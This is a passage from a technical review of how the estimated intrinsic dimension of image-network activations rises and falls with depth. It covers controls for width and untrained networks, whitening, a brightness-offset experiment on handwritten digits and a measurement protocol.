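When a sample mixes categories, the meaning of an estimate based on near neighbours depends on how well the layer separates them. In the early layers, an image's nearest neighbours often come from other categories, so the estimate describes the whole mixture. Once the categories have separated, the neighbours mostly belong to the image's own category, and the estimate is roughly the average dimension of the class manifolds.

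The values at the output fit this explanation. The estimate was about 20 for the mixed sample, and it averaged 19 when Doimo measured 895 categories separately, with 1,300 images each. Half of the categories had estimates between 18 and 21, and the full range was 13 to 29.

Measuring each category separately is the better default because it describes the same kind of object at every depth. A sample that mixes categories is useful for questions about the whole dataset, and it allows far more images per estimate. The rise and fall appears with both designs, but their values are not comparable in early layers.

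### When the profile appears during training

Doimo also trained a ResNet-152 from scratch for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured it during training. Before training, the dimensionality estimate only declined with depth. The peak had formed within the first 8 to 13 epochs, long before the first planned cut in the learning rate at epoch 30. For the rest of training, the estimates barely changed in the early layers and continued to fall in the later ones. The trained network reached about 78% accuracy, which is usual for this architecture.

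Ansuini and colleagues saw similar changes while training a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. The estimates rose in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. But in the last hidden layer, the estimate dropped quickly at first and then slowly increased again, even though the network was not noticeably overfitting. A measurement taken early in training can therefore show the peak reliably, but measuring the late layers requires a fully trained network.

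### A measurement protocol

The procedure below needs no special hardware. Schulte and Rügamer report that extracting one network's activations and computing each measure took less than an hour, and that their experiments on convolutional networks can run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Their code is public.

1. Choose at least five categories that are not all of one kind, with at least 500 images in each. Use the same images for every layer and every network, and note whether the network trained on them.
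2. Switch the network to evaluation mode, so that an image always produces the same activations, and prepare the images exactly as in training. If the network is fine-tuned, note which layers stayed frozen.
3. Record the pixels, every pooling layer or block end, every fully connected layer and the output. Where a layer has a ReLU, always record after it. Once the rough position of the peak is clear, add more layers on both sides.
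4. Treat all the activations of one image in one layer as a single point. Remove exact duplicates, which in the samples of Huang and colleagues left between 495 and 500 of the 500 points.
5. Estimate the dimension of each category separately with TwoNN, and again with a method that works at a larger scale, such as Gride or graph distances. Write down the exact formula and settings.
6. Repeat the estimates on separate halves and quarters of the images, at the peak as well as at the output. Halves with no images in common give a fairer idea of the random error than 90% subsamples do.
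7. Count how often each image is another image's nearest neighbour. If a few images dominate, remove them and measure again.
8. Run the same code on artificial data with the same number of points and a known dimension, both with and without noise. Include dimensions well above the estimated peak.
9. Measure an untrained copy of the network in the same way.
10. Plot every category's curve as well as the average, and state how you counted the layers. Give the position of the peak as the range between the measured layers on either side of it, and give its height only together with the results of step 8.

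## Controls, and why linear and nonlinear measures disagree

An estimate of dimensionality could rise and fall with depth because the layers grow and then shrink, or because convolution and pooling reshape any set of points, even in an untrained network. Controls for layer width and for training test these two explanations. Another control replaces the activations with Gaussian samples that have the same covariance matrix, to test whether the covariance alone can explain a low estimate.

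### Layer width

A layer's dimension cannot exceed its number of units. The small networks of Recanatesi and colleagues end in layers of 64 and 10 units, and their estimated dimensions are on the order of ten, so the narrow output may cause part of the final fall. The ImageNet networks have 1,000 output units and an estimated output dimension of only 10 to 20, so this limit does not contribute to the fall there.

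The estimate might also follow width even far below the ceiling. In VGG-16, the first two convolutional layers are the widest, with 3.2 million activations each. Width drops to a quarter of that at the first pooling layer and keeps falling afterwards. Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimate for ImageNet categories was still growing after width began to fall. Their experiment with 40 rendered objects separates the estimate from width less well, because the estimate was highest at the first pooling layer, the widest one they measured.

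Recanatesi and colleagues tested the effect of width directly by doubling the intermediate layers of their Fashion-MNIST network before training it. Accuracy rose by 2.1%, but the TwoNN and graph-distance estimates of dimensionality barely changed. This rules out estimates proportional to width, but it is weaker evidence against a slight dependence, such as one on the logarithm of width, because doubling all of these layers keeps their relative sizes the same.

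Networks with the same width in every layer are a stricter test of whether width causes the rise and fall in dimensionality. Schulte and Rügamer measured three language models with 4,096 activations in every layer, using 10,000 passages of text, and the estimated dimensionality still rose in the early layers. Recanatesi and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 200 units in each of its seven layers, and its estimated dimensionality still fell with depth. None of these networks is convolutional, but together with the VGG-16 result they make width an unlikely cause.

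### Untrained networks

An untrained copy has the same layers as the trained network but random weights. The published results conflict:

| Study | Network | Images | Estimator | Profile before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | VGG-16 | ImageNet, one category at a time | TwoNN | Flat |
| Ansuini and colleagues | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | TwoNN | Flat |
| Recanatesi and colleagues | Small convolutional network | Fashion-MNIST, one category at a time | TwoNN | Tends to rise in convolutional layers and fall in fully connected ones |
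| Recanatesi and colleagues | ResNet | CIFAR-10, one category at a time | TwoNN | Rises almost throughout |
| Doimo | ResNet-152 | ImageNet, 300 categories mixed | Gride | Falls from 45 after the first convolution to 18 |

Ansuini and colleagues explain their flat profile by arguing that a random layer acts much like a rotation. It preserves distances, so the low dimension of the input carries through. This is a good description of the weighted sums in a wide random layer, but it leaves out the ReLU. If two inputs have the same length and point in directions an angle $\theta$ apart, then after a wide random layer with a ReLU the cosine of the angle between them is

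$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

A random ReLU layer shrinks large angles proportionally more than small ones, so the distances to the first and second neighbours become closer to equal. One such layer raises the TwoNN estimate by about 7% if the neighbours are 30° apart and by about 17% if they are 60° apart. Recanatesi and colleagues measured an average increase of 16% from the ReLU. The formula for this shrinkage applies only roughly to convolutional layers, which reuse their weights across the image, but it shows that random weights don't guarantee a constant estimate across layers.

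Architecture probably explains part of the conflict. The closest comparison is on CIFAR-10. Both teams used TwoNN there, though they sampled the images differently, and the estimate stayed flat through VGG-16 but rose through the ResNet. The shortcuts in ResNets can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate fell in ResNet-152. ResNet-152 is much deeper than the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and Doimo gave it larger images from mixed categories. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

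The choice of estimator probably does not explain why Doimo's result differs from the others, because Gride with the second and fourth neighbours works at nearly the same scale as TwoNN. A larger change of scale does matter. In the untrained CIFAR-10 ResNet, TwoNN and graph distances gave clearly different values. Training then lowered the TwoNN dimension of the last layers but raised the graph-distance dimension of every layer. The graph-distance profile already rose and fell before training. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the untrained network extracts mainly local features, which affect the large-scale shape of the point cloud only after training.

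Whether a curve looks flat also depends on the scale of the plot. Ansuini and colleagues drew their ImageNet curves on an axis that runs to 400 to fit the linear counts. On that axis, the fall from 45 to 18 in Doimo's results would span only 7% of the height.

Batch normalization can cause a further discrepancy. In evaluation mode, it rescales activations with averages stored during training. An untrained copy of the network has only default values, so it effectively runs without normalization unless one first passes some images through it in training mode. A report of an untrained profile should state whether this was done and include several random initializations.

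The studies agree better on what training does to the early and middle layers. With nearest-neighbour estimators, all three found that it raises the estimate there. The increase was large in VGG-16 and slight in the networks of Recanatesi and colleagues. Near the output, training lowered the estimate in both of those studies, but in ResNet-152 the value was about the same before training (18) as after it (about 20). The high peak in ImageNet networks is thus a product of training, but a modest rise in a small network may come from the architecture. The difference between the trained and untrained values at each layer is better evidence of learning than the trained curve alone. (Shuffled labels are a control for the later fall.)

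### A Gaussian copy of the last hidden layer

A low TwoNN estimate might mean only that most of the variance lies in a few directions. To test this, Ansuini and colleagues generated points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations in VGG-16's last hidden layer. One can generate each point by multiplying every eigenvector of the covariance matrix by an independent Gaussian random number, with variance equal to its eigenvalue, and adding up the results. The generated points have the same linear dimensionality as the activations but lack any structure beyond the covariance.

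The estimate for the real activations was low and stable as the number of images grew, while the estimate for the copy was much higher and kept rising. Since both datasets had the same size and covariance, neither the sample size nor the spread of the eigenvalues can explain the low value for the real data.

Ansuini and colleagues describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, which can't be literally true. The estimate for the real data is about 18, so the estimate for the copy would have to be about 1,800. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would return only about 350 for 2,000 points from a Gaussian with equal variance in all 4,096 directions of this layer, and less than 400 for 10,000 points. Unequal variances would lower these values. The gap was therefore probably no more than about twentyfold, which is still far too large to be an accident of sampling.

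The test shows strong nonlinear structure, but not necessarily curvature. The images came from all the ImageNet categories, and a trained network gathers images of one category into a cluster. Many small, flat clusters pointing in different directions would also have a high linear dimensionality and a low nearest-neighbour estimate. Comparing a single category with a Gaussian copy of it would better test whether the class manifold is curved.

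### Two hundred directions and a dimension of 18

The comparison of principal components (about 200 dimensions) with TwoNN (about 18) for the same layer avoids most of this problem because it uses one category at a time. Ansuini and colleagues first gave every unit the same variance, which increases the weight of units that rarely respond, but they report similar results without this step. Across layers and networks, the linear count was about one or two orders of magnitude higher than the TwoNN estimate.

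A convolutional layer can produce such a gap. Suppose one kernel detects a bright spot, and its feature map is a ring of 100 units. As the spot moves around the ring, it fully activates a unit when directly on it and partially activates two neighbours when between them. The spot's position determines every activation, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But different positions activate different units, so the activations trace a curve that bends through almost every available direction. The covariance matrix has 99 non-zero eigenvalues, and the largest is only about three times the smallest. The participation ratio is 88, and it takes about 80 directions to account for 90% of the variance.

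A linear count can therefore be high in any network that represents the positions of features, trained or not. This may be why Ansuini and colleagues found similar linear profiles in trained and random copies of VGG-16, but very different TwoNN profiles. In that network, the 90% count is a poor measure of the effect of training. Other linear measures may be more informative, since Schulte and Rügamer found that the entropy of the eigenvalues closely follows the nearest-neighbour estimates in trained networks.

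Linear and nonlinear measures can move in opposite directions. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reports that in a speech-recognition network given clean speech, the participation ratio fell from 57 at layer 15 to 37 at the final layer, while the TwoNN estimate rose from 9.0 to 12.3 on the same activations. The paper attributes this to variance becoming concentrated in fewer directions without any loss of intrinsic dimension. Stretching a cloud of points along one axis has this effect, because the weaker directions still separate near neighbours.

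A linear measure doesn't always give a higher value than a nonlinear one. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), the participation ratio for ordinary text was lower than the TwoNN estimate. That many principal components captured only 60–80% of the variance, too little to contain the whole manifold, so the paper relied on the number of components needed to capture 99%. A gap between a linear measure and TwoNN is evidence of curvature only if the linear measure counts nearly all the directions the cloud occupies.

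Where noise makes TwoNN unreliable, the participation ratio is not a safe substitute. In Adly's calibration on noisy spheres, it missed the nonlinear structure.

### Treating each position as a data point

Janik and Witaszczyk found a profile that seems to contradict the fall. They measured ResNet-56, a network for 32 by 32 pixel images whose three main blocks have 16, 32 and 64 channels (each channel is the feature map of one kernel). Their effective dimension, the effective rank of the channels, rose fairly smoothly through the network and dropped only in the last convolutional layers. They attribute the drop to the small number of categories, since the network must combine its features into ten scores. Their curves stop before the average pooling and the output, where much of the remaining reduction could happen.

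Janik and Witaszczyk differ mainly in treating each position in the feature maps, rather than each image, as a data point. In the last block, each image supplies 64 points, so their 10,000 test images give 640,000 points in a 64-dimensional space. With this many points, a shortage of data is not a concern, but the measure no longer describes how features are arranged within an image.

For the sliding spot, this choice leads to three different results from the same activations, all calculated correctly. Treating the whole map as one data point gives a participation ratio of 88. Treating each position as a data point gives one dimension, because there is only one channel. Averaging the map over all positions, another common way of reducing convolutional activations, leaves no variation, because the total activation is the same wherever the spot is.

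Two other features of the design favour a late rise. The number of channels doubles from one block to the next, which raises the maximum dimensionality from 16 to 64. The sample also mixes all the categories, so directions that separate categories add to the count. TwoNN applied to one category excludes those directions.

Training raised the effective dimension in the last block of ResNet-56 but lowered the TwoNN estimate in the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The effective dimension was also higher for harder tasks. It was higher for CIFAR-10 than for coloured versions of handwritten digits, and cutting the images into tiles and shuffling them in the same way for every image raised it further. Janik and Witaszczyk interpret a higher effective dimension as a richer set of features, which is compatible with a class manifold of lower intrinsic dimension.

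A later study supplies the untrained control. Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2023), in *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence*, applied the same measure to ResNet-18, using simulated images of turbulent and chaotic fluid flow. They kept the test images the same and changed only the weights:

| Weights of ResNet-18 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.3 | 36 | 50 | 44.4 |
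| Trained on ImageNet | 24.4 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 42.1 |
| Trained to tell turbulence from chaos | 7.5 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Random weights already produce a rise and a slight fall, so this shape is not evidence of learning. Training on ImageNet makes the rise steeper, while training on the flow images nearly removes it. The flow-image task was so easy that the network reached 100% accuracy after one pass through the data, and a few features were enough to solve it. When Whittaker and colleagues trained the network to distinguish cats from dogs, the measure again rose strongly before falling at the last stage.

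### Which conclusions need which measure

A late rise in channel dimensionality doesn't refute a late fall in intrinsic dimension, and a flat linear profile doesn't refute a nearest-neighbour peak. Each type of claim needs its own measurement:

| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Fewer coordinates are enough to locate an image among similar ones | A nearest-neighbour estimate at several scales, checked on data of known dimension |
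| The class manifold is curved | A nearest-neighbour estimate and a nearly complete linear count on the same images of one category, with a Gaussian copy as a control |
| Variance is spread over more linear directions | The participation ratio or effective rank, corrected for the number of images |
| The channels represent more varied local patterns | The effective dimension with each position as a data point, reported with the number of channels |
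| Training causes the rise or the fall | The same measure, images and layers in the trained network and in several untrained copies |

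## Testing whether correlated low-level features cause the rise

Ansuini and colleagues hypothesize that the estimated dimension rises because the early layers remove variation in low-level features that reveal little about the category. Photographs of koalas differ in overall brightness, contrast and other such features. Each feature changes many pixels together, so it stretches the cloud of input images along a few directions, and the estimated dimension starts low. With this variation removed, finer differences between images would make up more of the distance between points, and the estimate would rise. Ansuini and colleagues compare the process to "a sort of whitening".

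For this explanation to be right, natural images must contain strong shared variation, early layers must reduce it, and the rise should shrink or vanish in images that lack it. There is good evidence for the first claim and much less for the other two.

### Correlated pixels in natural images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and the correlation weakens with distance. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes a 1987 experiment in which Kersten tested how predictable pixels are by having people guess the missing ones in pictures with 16 grey levels. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated that a pixel carries about 1.4 bits of information, out of a maximum of four.

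The same regularity appears when we write an image as a sum of wave-like gratings. A grating's spatial frequency $f$ is the number of cycles that fit across the image, and its power is its variance across images. In natural images, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$. One common explanation is that the world has similar statistics at every magnification. Other proposed causes are edges, which have this spectrum on their own, and the distribution of objects' sizes and distances.

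If the statistics are the same at every position in the image, the gratings are principal components and their powers are the covariance eigenvalues. The participation ratio then follows from the $1/f^2$ law alone. With overall brightness excluded, it is about 180 for greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, although the images vary in all 50,175 remaining directions. Natural images therefore have the low effective dimensionality that the hypothesis requires.

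### What whitening does to the cloud

Whitening rotates the cloud onto its principal components and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the covariance matrix is $C=U\Lambda U^{\top}$, with the eigenvectors in the columns of $U$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, the whitened point is

$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(x-\bar{x}).$$

The covariance matrix of the whitened data is $\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}CU\Lambda^{-1/2}=I$, so every eigenvalue is one and the participation ratio equals the number of directions. For example, two pixels with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, which gives a participation ratio of 1.1. Whitening raises it to 2. For images with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, whitening amounts to multiplying the amplitude of each grating by $f$, which raises the participation ratio from 180 to 50,175.

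Whitening is reversible, so the true dimension stays the same. An estimate from neighbour distances can still rise, because whitening makes the distances more equal. For Gaussian data, the squared distance between two random points has mean $2S_1$ and variance $8S_2$, where $S_1$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $S_2$ the sum of their squares. Its relative spread is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{8S_2}}{2S_1}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\mathrm{PR}}}.$$

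That is about 10% when the participation ratio is 180 and 0.6% when it is 50,175, so the TwoNN estimate would rise too. The two measures are linked in this way when the variance is spread over many directions. If one direction dominates, a point's nearest neighbours are mostly the points close to it along that direction, and TwoNN depends largely on how those points differ in the other directions.

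The whitening matrix has to come from a much larger set of images, separate from those being measured. Whitening 500 photographs with their own covariance matrix puts every pair exactly the same distance apart, because there are fewer images than pixels. All the ratios $r_2/r_1$ then equal one, and the TwoNN estimate is infinite whatever the photographs show. Rescaling the gratings is easier because it requires only the average power at each frequency.

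Whitening removes only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Simoncelli and Olshausen show a whitened photograph in which lines, edges and contours are still plainly visible. These structures depend on relationships among many pixels at once, which a covariance matrix does not capture.

### How a filter cancels brightness

A convolutional layer with small kernels cannot carry out an arbitrary whitening, but it can easily remove a brightness offset. If a constant $c$ is added to every pixel under a kernel with weights $w_j$, the output becomes

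$$\sum_j w_j(x_j+c)=\sum_j w_jx_j+c\sum_j w_j.$$

When the weights sum to zero, the last term is zero and the offset has no effect on this layer or any later one. This is true of a 3 by 3 kernel with 8 in the centre and −1 elsewhere, and of any kernel that subtracts one side of an edge from the other.

Whitening shrinks the variance along the brightness direction to match that of the other directions, so each image's brightness can still be recovered. A layer with only zero-mean kernels cancels the brightness offset, which reduces that variance to zero and discards the brightness information. This lowers the true dimension by one if brightness varied independently of everything else.

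The two operations also treat the other spatial frequencies differently. A kernel that subtracts neighbouring pixels amplifies coarse gratings roughly in proportion to $f$, provided they vary along the direction of the subtraction. This multiplies their power by $f^2$, which cancels the $1/f^2$ law and nearly whitens the image in that direction. The kernel with 8 in the centre amplifies coarse gratings in proportion to $f^2$ and overcorrects, leaving more power at fine scales than at coarse ones.

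Neither operation removes differences in contrast. Doubling an image's contrast doubles the output of a zero-mean kernel. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a related dependence in natural images, where the outputs of two filters can be uncorrelated even though one varies more widely when the other is large. No further linear step removes this dependence, but dividing each output by a weighted sum of its neighbours' magnitudes does.

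The usual preprocessing of ImageNet photographs also leaves brightness differences in place. It subtracts the same average colour from every image, which shifts the whole cloud of data points without changing its shape.

The hypothesis also predicts little or no rise in untrained networks. Independent random weights rarely add up to zero, and on average they amplify all spatial frequencies equally, so random kernels should leave the falling spectrum as it is. The flat profile of untrained VGG-16 fits this prediction, but the rise that Recanatesi and colleagues measured in an untrained ResNet does not.

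### Decorrelation in the eye and brain

The idea that early processing removes correlations comes from neuroscience. In 1961 Horace Barlow suggested that early sensory neurons remove redundancy from their input, so that fewer cells transmit the same information. Simoncelli and Olshausen credit the first quantitative test to Srinivasan and colleagues, who in 1982 measured correlations in natural scenes and calculated how strongly neighbouring light receptors should inhibit one another to cancel them. The result closely matched recordings from cells in a fly's eye.

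*What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (Atick and Redlich, 1992) extended the theory to account for noise. Fine detail has little power in natural images, so whitening has to amplify it strongly, which also amplifies the noise of the receptors. The paper's optimal filter therefore whitens the image only as far as noise allows. In dim light, where noise is relatively strong, the filter averages over larger areas instead.

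A fixed filter can whiten only the kind of input it matches. Dan and colleagues showed this in 1996 with cells in an anaesthetized cat's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The cells' responses had roughly equal power at all temporal frequencies when the cat saw natural movies, but their power increased with frequency when it saw white noise, which already has equal power at all frequencies. A trained network also has fixed kernels, so giving it whitened images that it never saw in training could produce a misleading profile.

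Later recordings suggest that the retina removes only some of the correlations in natural scenes. In *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016) recorded 152 output cells of the salamander retina during natural movies. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025) question whether the predicted decorrelation holds when the gaze shifts.

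Ansuini and colleagues also cite recordings from mouse visual cortex as consistent with an early expansion. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reported that these responses to natural images were high-dimensional, but that the variance of the $n$th principal component fell as $1/n$. The same law held when the mice saw whitened images. A reanalysis, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, found a broken power law instead, in which the rate of decline changes partway along the spectrum. Under either law the variances are far from equal, so the cortical responses are not white. The comparison with biology makes the hypothesis plausible but is not evidence about convolutional networks.

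### Adding random brightness to handwritten digits

The direct evidence comes from an experiment on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. A small network trained on these pictures had shown no initial rise in dimensionality. Ansuini and colleagues reasoned that the digits might lack the shared variation found in photographs, so they added some to the pictures.

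They drew a random number $\xi$ between 0 and 1 for each picture, multiplied it by a strength $s=100$ (written $\lambda$ in their paper), and added the result to every pixel:

$$x^{\star}=x+s\,\xi\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The offset was the same for all the pixels in a picture, varied from picture to picture, and had no connection with the digit.

They then trained the same architecture on the altered pictures. It has two convolutional layers, the first with 32 3 by 3 kernels and the second with 64, each followed by max-pooling, and then two fully connected layers of 128 and 10 units. For the original pictures, they estimated the dimension at every layer with TwoNN, using 2,000 test pictures and averaging over 50 random subsamples of 1,800.

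The offset lowered the estimated dimensionality of the input from about 13 to about 3. The network still recognised about 98% of the digits, and the dimensionality now rose and then fell through its layers.

### Why the offset lowers the estimate

The effect on the covariance matrix can be calculated exactly. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the offset adds a variance of $s^2/12$ to each of the $n$ pixels and the same amount to the covariance of every pair. Since the offset is independent of the digit, the new matrix is

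$$C^{\star}=C+\frac{s^2}{12}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}=C+\frac{n s^2}{12}\,uu^{\top},\qquad u=\frac{\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The unit vector $u$ points in the direction in which all pixels brighten together. The added term has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $ns^2/12$, which is about 653,000 for $n=784$ pixels and $s=100$.

How much this matters depends on the pixel scale, which the paper does not state. If black is 0 and white is 1, the variances of all the pixels in the original digits add up to only about 53. Let $T$ be that total and $E$ the added eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of $C^{\star}$ is at least $E$, so

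$$\mathrm{PR}\le\frac{(E+T)^2}{E^2}=\left(1+\frac{T}{E}\right)^2\approx1.0002.$$

The participation ratio of the original digits is about 30, so the offset makes the data almost perfectly one-dimensional by this measure. If the pixels ranged from 0 to 255, the digits' total variance would be about 3.4 million, and the offset would account for only 16% of the new total. The large drop in the TwoNN estimate therefore suggests that the pixels ranged from 0 to 1 or over a similarly small interval.

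The TwoNN estimate does not fall all the way to one because the digits' shapes still affect the distance ratios. Among 1,800 pictures sorted by brightness, adjacent offsets differ by about 0.056 per pixel on average, which corresponds to a distance of $0.056\times\sqrt{784}\approx1.6$. Two random digits are about 10 apart because of their shapes, so a picture's nearest neighbour is not always the one closest in brightness. With more pictures, each one would have more neighbours of nearly equal brightness, and the estimate would rise again. Anyone repeating the experiment should report both the pixel scale and the number of pictures.

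Adding the offset lowers the estimate by about ten but raises the true dimension of the input by one. The offset needs one extra coordinate, which can be read from a corner pixel because the background of a digit is black. If the first layer cancels the offset, the true dimension falls by one while the estimate rises. The rise in the estimate would therefore be compatible with the proof that true dimension cannot rise through such a network.

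This network could cancel the offset completely because it appears to add no border around the images. Its first fully connected layer receives 1,600 inputs, or 64 maps of 5 by 5, the size that results when no border is added. Many larger networks, including VGG-16, surround each image with zeros. A zero-mean kernel at the edge then covers some pixels with the offset and some without it, so part of the offset remains along the border.

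### What the digits can show about photographs

The experiment shows that shared, irrelevant variation can produce a rise, but it used only one small network and one kind of variation. The result was also nearly inevitable, because once the offset has lowered the input estimate to 3, a network that classifies the digits correctly has to undo the stretching somewhere, which will probably raise the estimate.

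Ansuini and colleagues also trained the two networks differently. They used 200 epochs without momentum, a method that carries part of each weight change over into the next, for the original digits, and 5,000 epochs with momentum and a lower learning rate for the altered digits. These differences cannot affect the drop at the input, but they could account for some of the difference between the curves in later layers.

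The offset is also far stronger than any brightness difference between photographs. Its standard deviation is 29 times the full range from black to white. A more realistic offset, with strength $s=1$, adds an eigenvalue of 65. This would still lower the participation ratio of the digits from about 30 to about 3. But TwoNN would probably hardly change, because the offsets would spread the pictures over a length of only 28, and each picture's nearest neighbours could still come from hundreds of others of similar brightness. Overall brightness can therefore dominate a linear measure without noticeably lowering a nearest-neighbour estimate.

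Real photographs offer some support for the first part of the hypothesis. Equalizing brightness and contrast raised Huang, Chen and Chung's Profiled estimate for the pixels of koala images from 45 to 70, so these two features lower at least one estimate at the input. The comparison covers only pixels, so it does not show whether early layers raise the estimate by removing the same features.

One layer of zero-mean kernels can cancel a brightness offset, but in a 152-layer network dimensionality keeps rising until somewhere between layers 30 and 61. Such a long rise must involve something else, such as the gradual removal of more complex correlations or the network's nonlinear steps. Input correlations alone also cannot explain why AlexNet, given the same photographs, has a lower peak.

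Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) offer a similar explanation of the rise in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They point out that multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor makes the manifold look one-dimensional, so a network that suppresses this coordinate would appear to increase the dimension. They also measured dimensionality in a convolutional network trained on artificial data. Each category in these data is a set of high-level features, each feature consists of smaller ones, and several combinations of small features can stand for the same larger one. They scaled the inputs so that every position had zero mean and unit variance across its channels.

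In this network the estimated dimension fell from the input onwards, without first rising. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this to the data having no irrelevant or noisy directions. The result fits the hypothesis, and because the inputs were scaled, the experiment is close to a test with whitened images. But the artificial data differ from photographs in many other ways, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a stretched direction added. They also used a different estimator, based on how quickly the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the number of points grows.

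### Measuring decorrelation layer by layer

A more direct approach is to measure how correlated the units in each layer are. *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks* (Haiping Huang, 2017) did this in theory and in simulations, using fully connected networks with random weights and the same number of units in every layer. With weakly correlated Gaussian inputs, the participation ratio fell from layer to layer at every width tested.

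A simplified version without the nonlinear step shows why. Each unit in a random layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so even independent inputs lead to slightly correlated outputs. For $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the participation ratio changes approximately as

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{out}}}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{in}}}+\frac{1}{n}.$$

One such layer reduces white inputs with 1,000 dimensions to about 500. Ten such layers reduce a participation ratio of 50 to about 33. Huang's full derivation has the same form, with each layer adding a positive term to the denominator. *Weakly-correlated synapses promote dimension reduction in deep neural networks* (2020) extends this work to weakly correlated weights.

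Haiping Huang also trained deep belief networks, which learn to reproduce their inputs without labels, on 60,000 artificial examples. After training, the covariance between units fell from the input to the first layer and stayed low in later layers. The participation ratio was also lower in the hidden layers than at the input. Weaker covariance thus accompanied lower dimensionality in these networks, whereas the hypothesis links decorrelation to a rise in dimensionality.

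The two findings are compatible, because covariances also shrink when activations become smaller overall. To test the hypothesis one should use correlation coefficients, which do not depend on the size of the activations. If every unit is scaled to the same variance and $q$ is the average squared correlation between different units, then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,q}.$$

Small average correlations have a large effect on the participation ratio in wide layers. With 1,000 units, a typical correlation of 0.1 gives $q=0.01$ and a participation ratio of about 91. Halving the correlation to 0.05 raises the ratio to about 286. The estimate of $q$ needs correcting for the number of images, because with 500 images, even unrelated units give an estimate of about 0.002.

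These networks had no convolutions, and neither their inputs nor their training resembled ImageNet classification. Their results show that decorrelation can be measured at each layer, but not whether it accompanies the rise in dimensionality in an image classifier.

### Experiments that would test the hypothesis

The most informative experiment would train two copies of a network, one on ordinary photographs and one on whitened versions of them, with the same training schedule and several random initializations. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy should start with a higher dimensionality estimate and show a much smaller rise. It must be trained on the whitened images because an ordinary network's kernels are adapted to the $1/f^2$ spectrum of photographs. Whitening also amplifies fine-scale noise and compression artefacts, which could by themselves raise the estimate at the input.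 To check for this, a third copy could be trained on photographs in which only brightness and contrast have been equalized.

In an ordinary trained network, one could also track $q$, the power at each spatial frequency, and the TwoNN estimate through all the early layers. The hypothesis predicts that the estimate rises at the layers where the correlations fall. If the correlations disappear in the first layer but the estimate keeps rising for another thirty layers, their removal cannot be the whole cause.

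The digit experiment could be repeated with offsets of 0, 1, 10 and 100 and identical training, to find out how strong the shared variation must be to cause the rise. The original offset affected all pixels together and was also irrelevant to the label. A second experiment could separate these properties by making brightness part of the label, for example by treating bright and dark versions of each digit as separate categories. The network would then have to keep the brightness information. If the estimate still rose, the rise would come from rescaling a dominant direction and would not require the network to discard anything.

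## Tracking the loss of brightness and contrast information in networks and rat cortex

If early layers raise the estimated dimension by removing differences in brightness and contrast, information about both should disappear over the same layers. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) looked for this loss in the units of VGG-16. They also estimated dimension in the visual cortex of rats, where earlier recordings had shown a similar loss. The loss of information and the rise in dimension match only loosely in both the network and the rat, although the researchers conclude that the rat result "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

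### Mutual information between a unit and its patch of the image

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a property $X$ of the image, such as brightness, and a unit's activation $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose half of all images are bright and half are dark, and a unit is active for half of the images. If it is active for exactly the bright images, its activation carries one bit of information about brightness. If activity and brightness match for 75% of the images, it carries 0.19 bits, and if they match for 50%, it carries none.

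Muratore and colleagues showed 1,500 ImageNet images to a trained VGG-16 and to an untrained copy. They picked 250 units at random in each convolutional and fully connected layer, and recorded the convolutional units' activations before the ReLU. For each unit, they measured brightness, contrast, edge orientation and corners only within its receptive field, the part of the image that affects it. They sorted the unit's activations into 20 bins, did the same for each property, and computed the mutual information between the two. They divided this by the property's entropy, the most information any unit could carry about it, to get a value between 0 and 1, and averaged that value over the units in each layer.

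Too few images make mutual information look too high, because chance patterns in the bins resemble a real relationship. By a standard approximation, 20 bins for each quantity and 1,500 images inflate the result by up to 0.17 bits. Muratore and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this error. For orientation, they kept only the 200 units and 500 images with the clearest edges, and using a third as many images triples the error. They also left out the first two layers, whose receptive fields are too small to have a meaningful orientation. The corner measurement is probably the least reliable, because it uses pairs of orientations and only 400 images. If each orientation had 20 bins, there would be as many possible pairs as images.

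### Where the information peaks in VGG-16

| Property | Definition | Peak in the trained network | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
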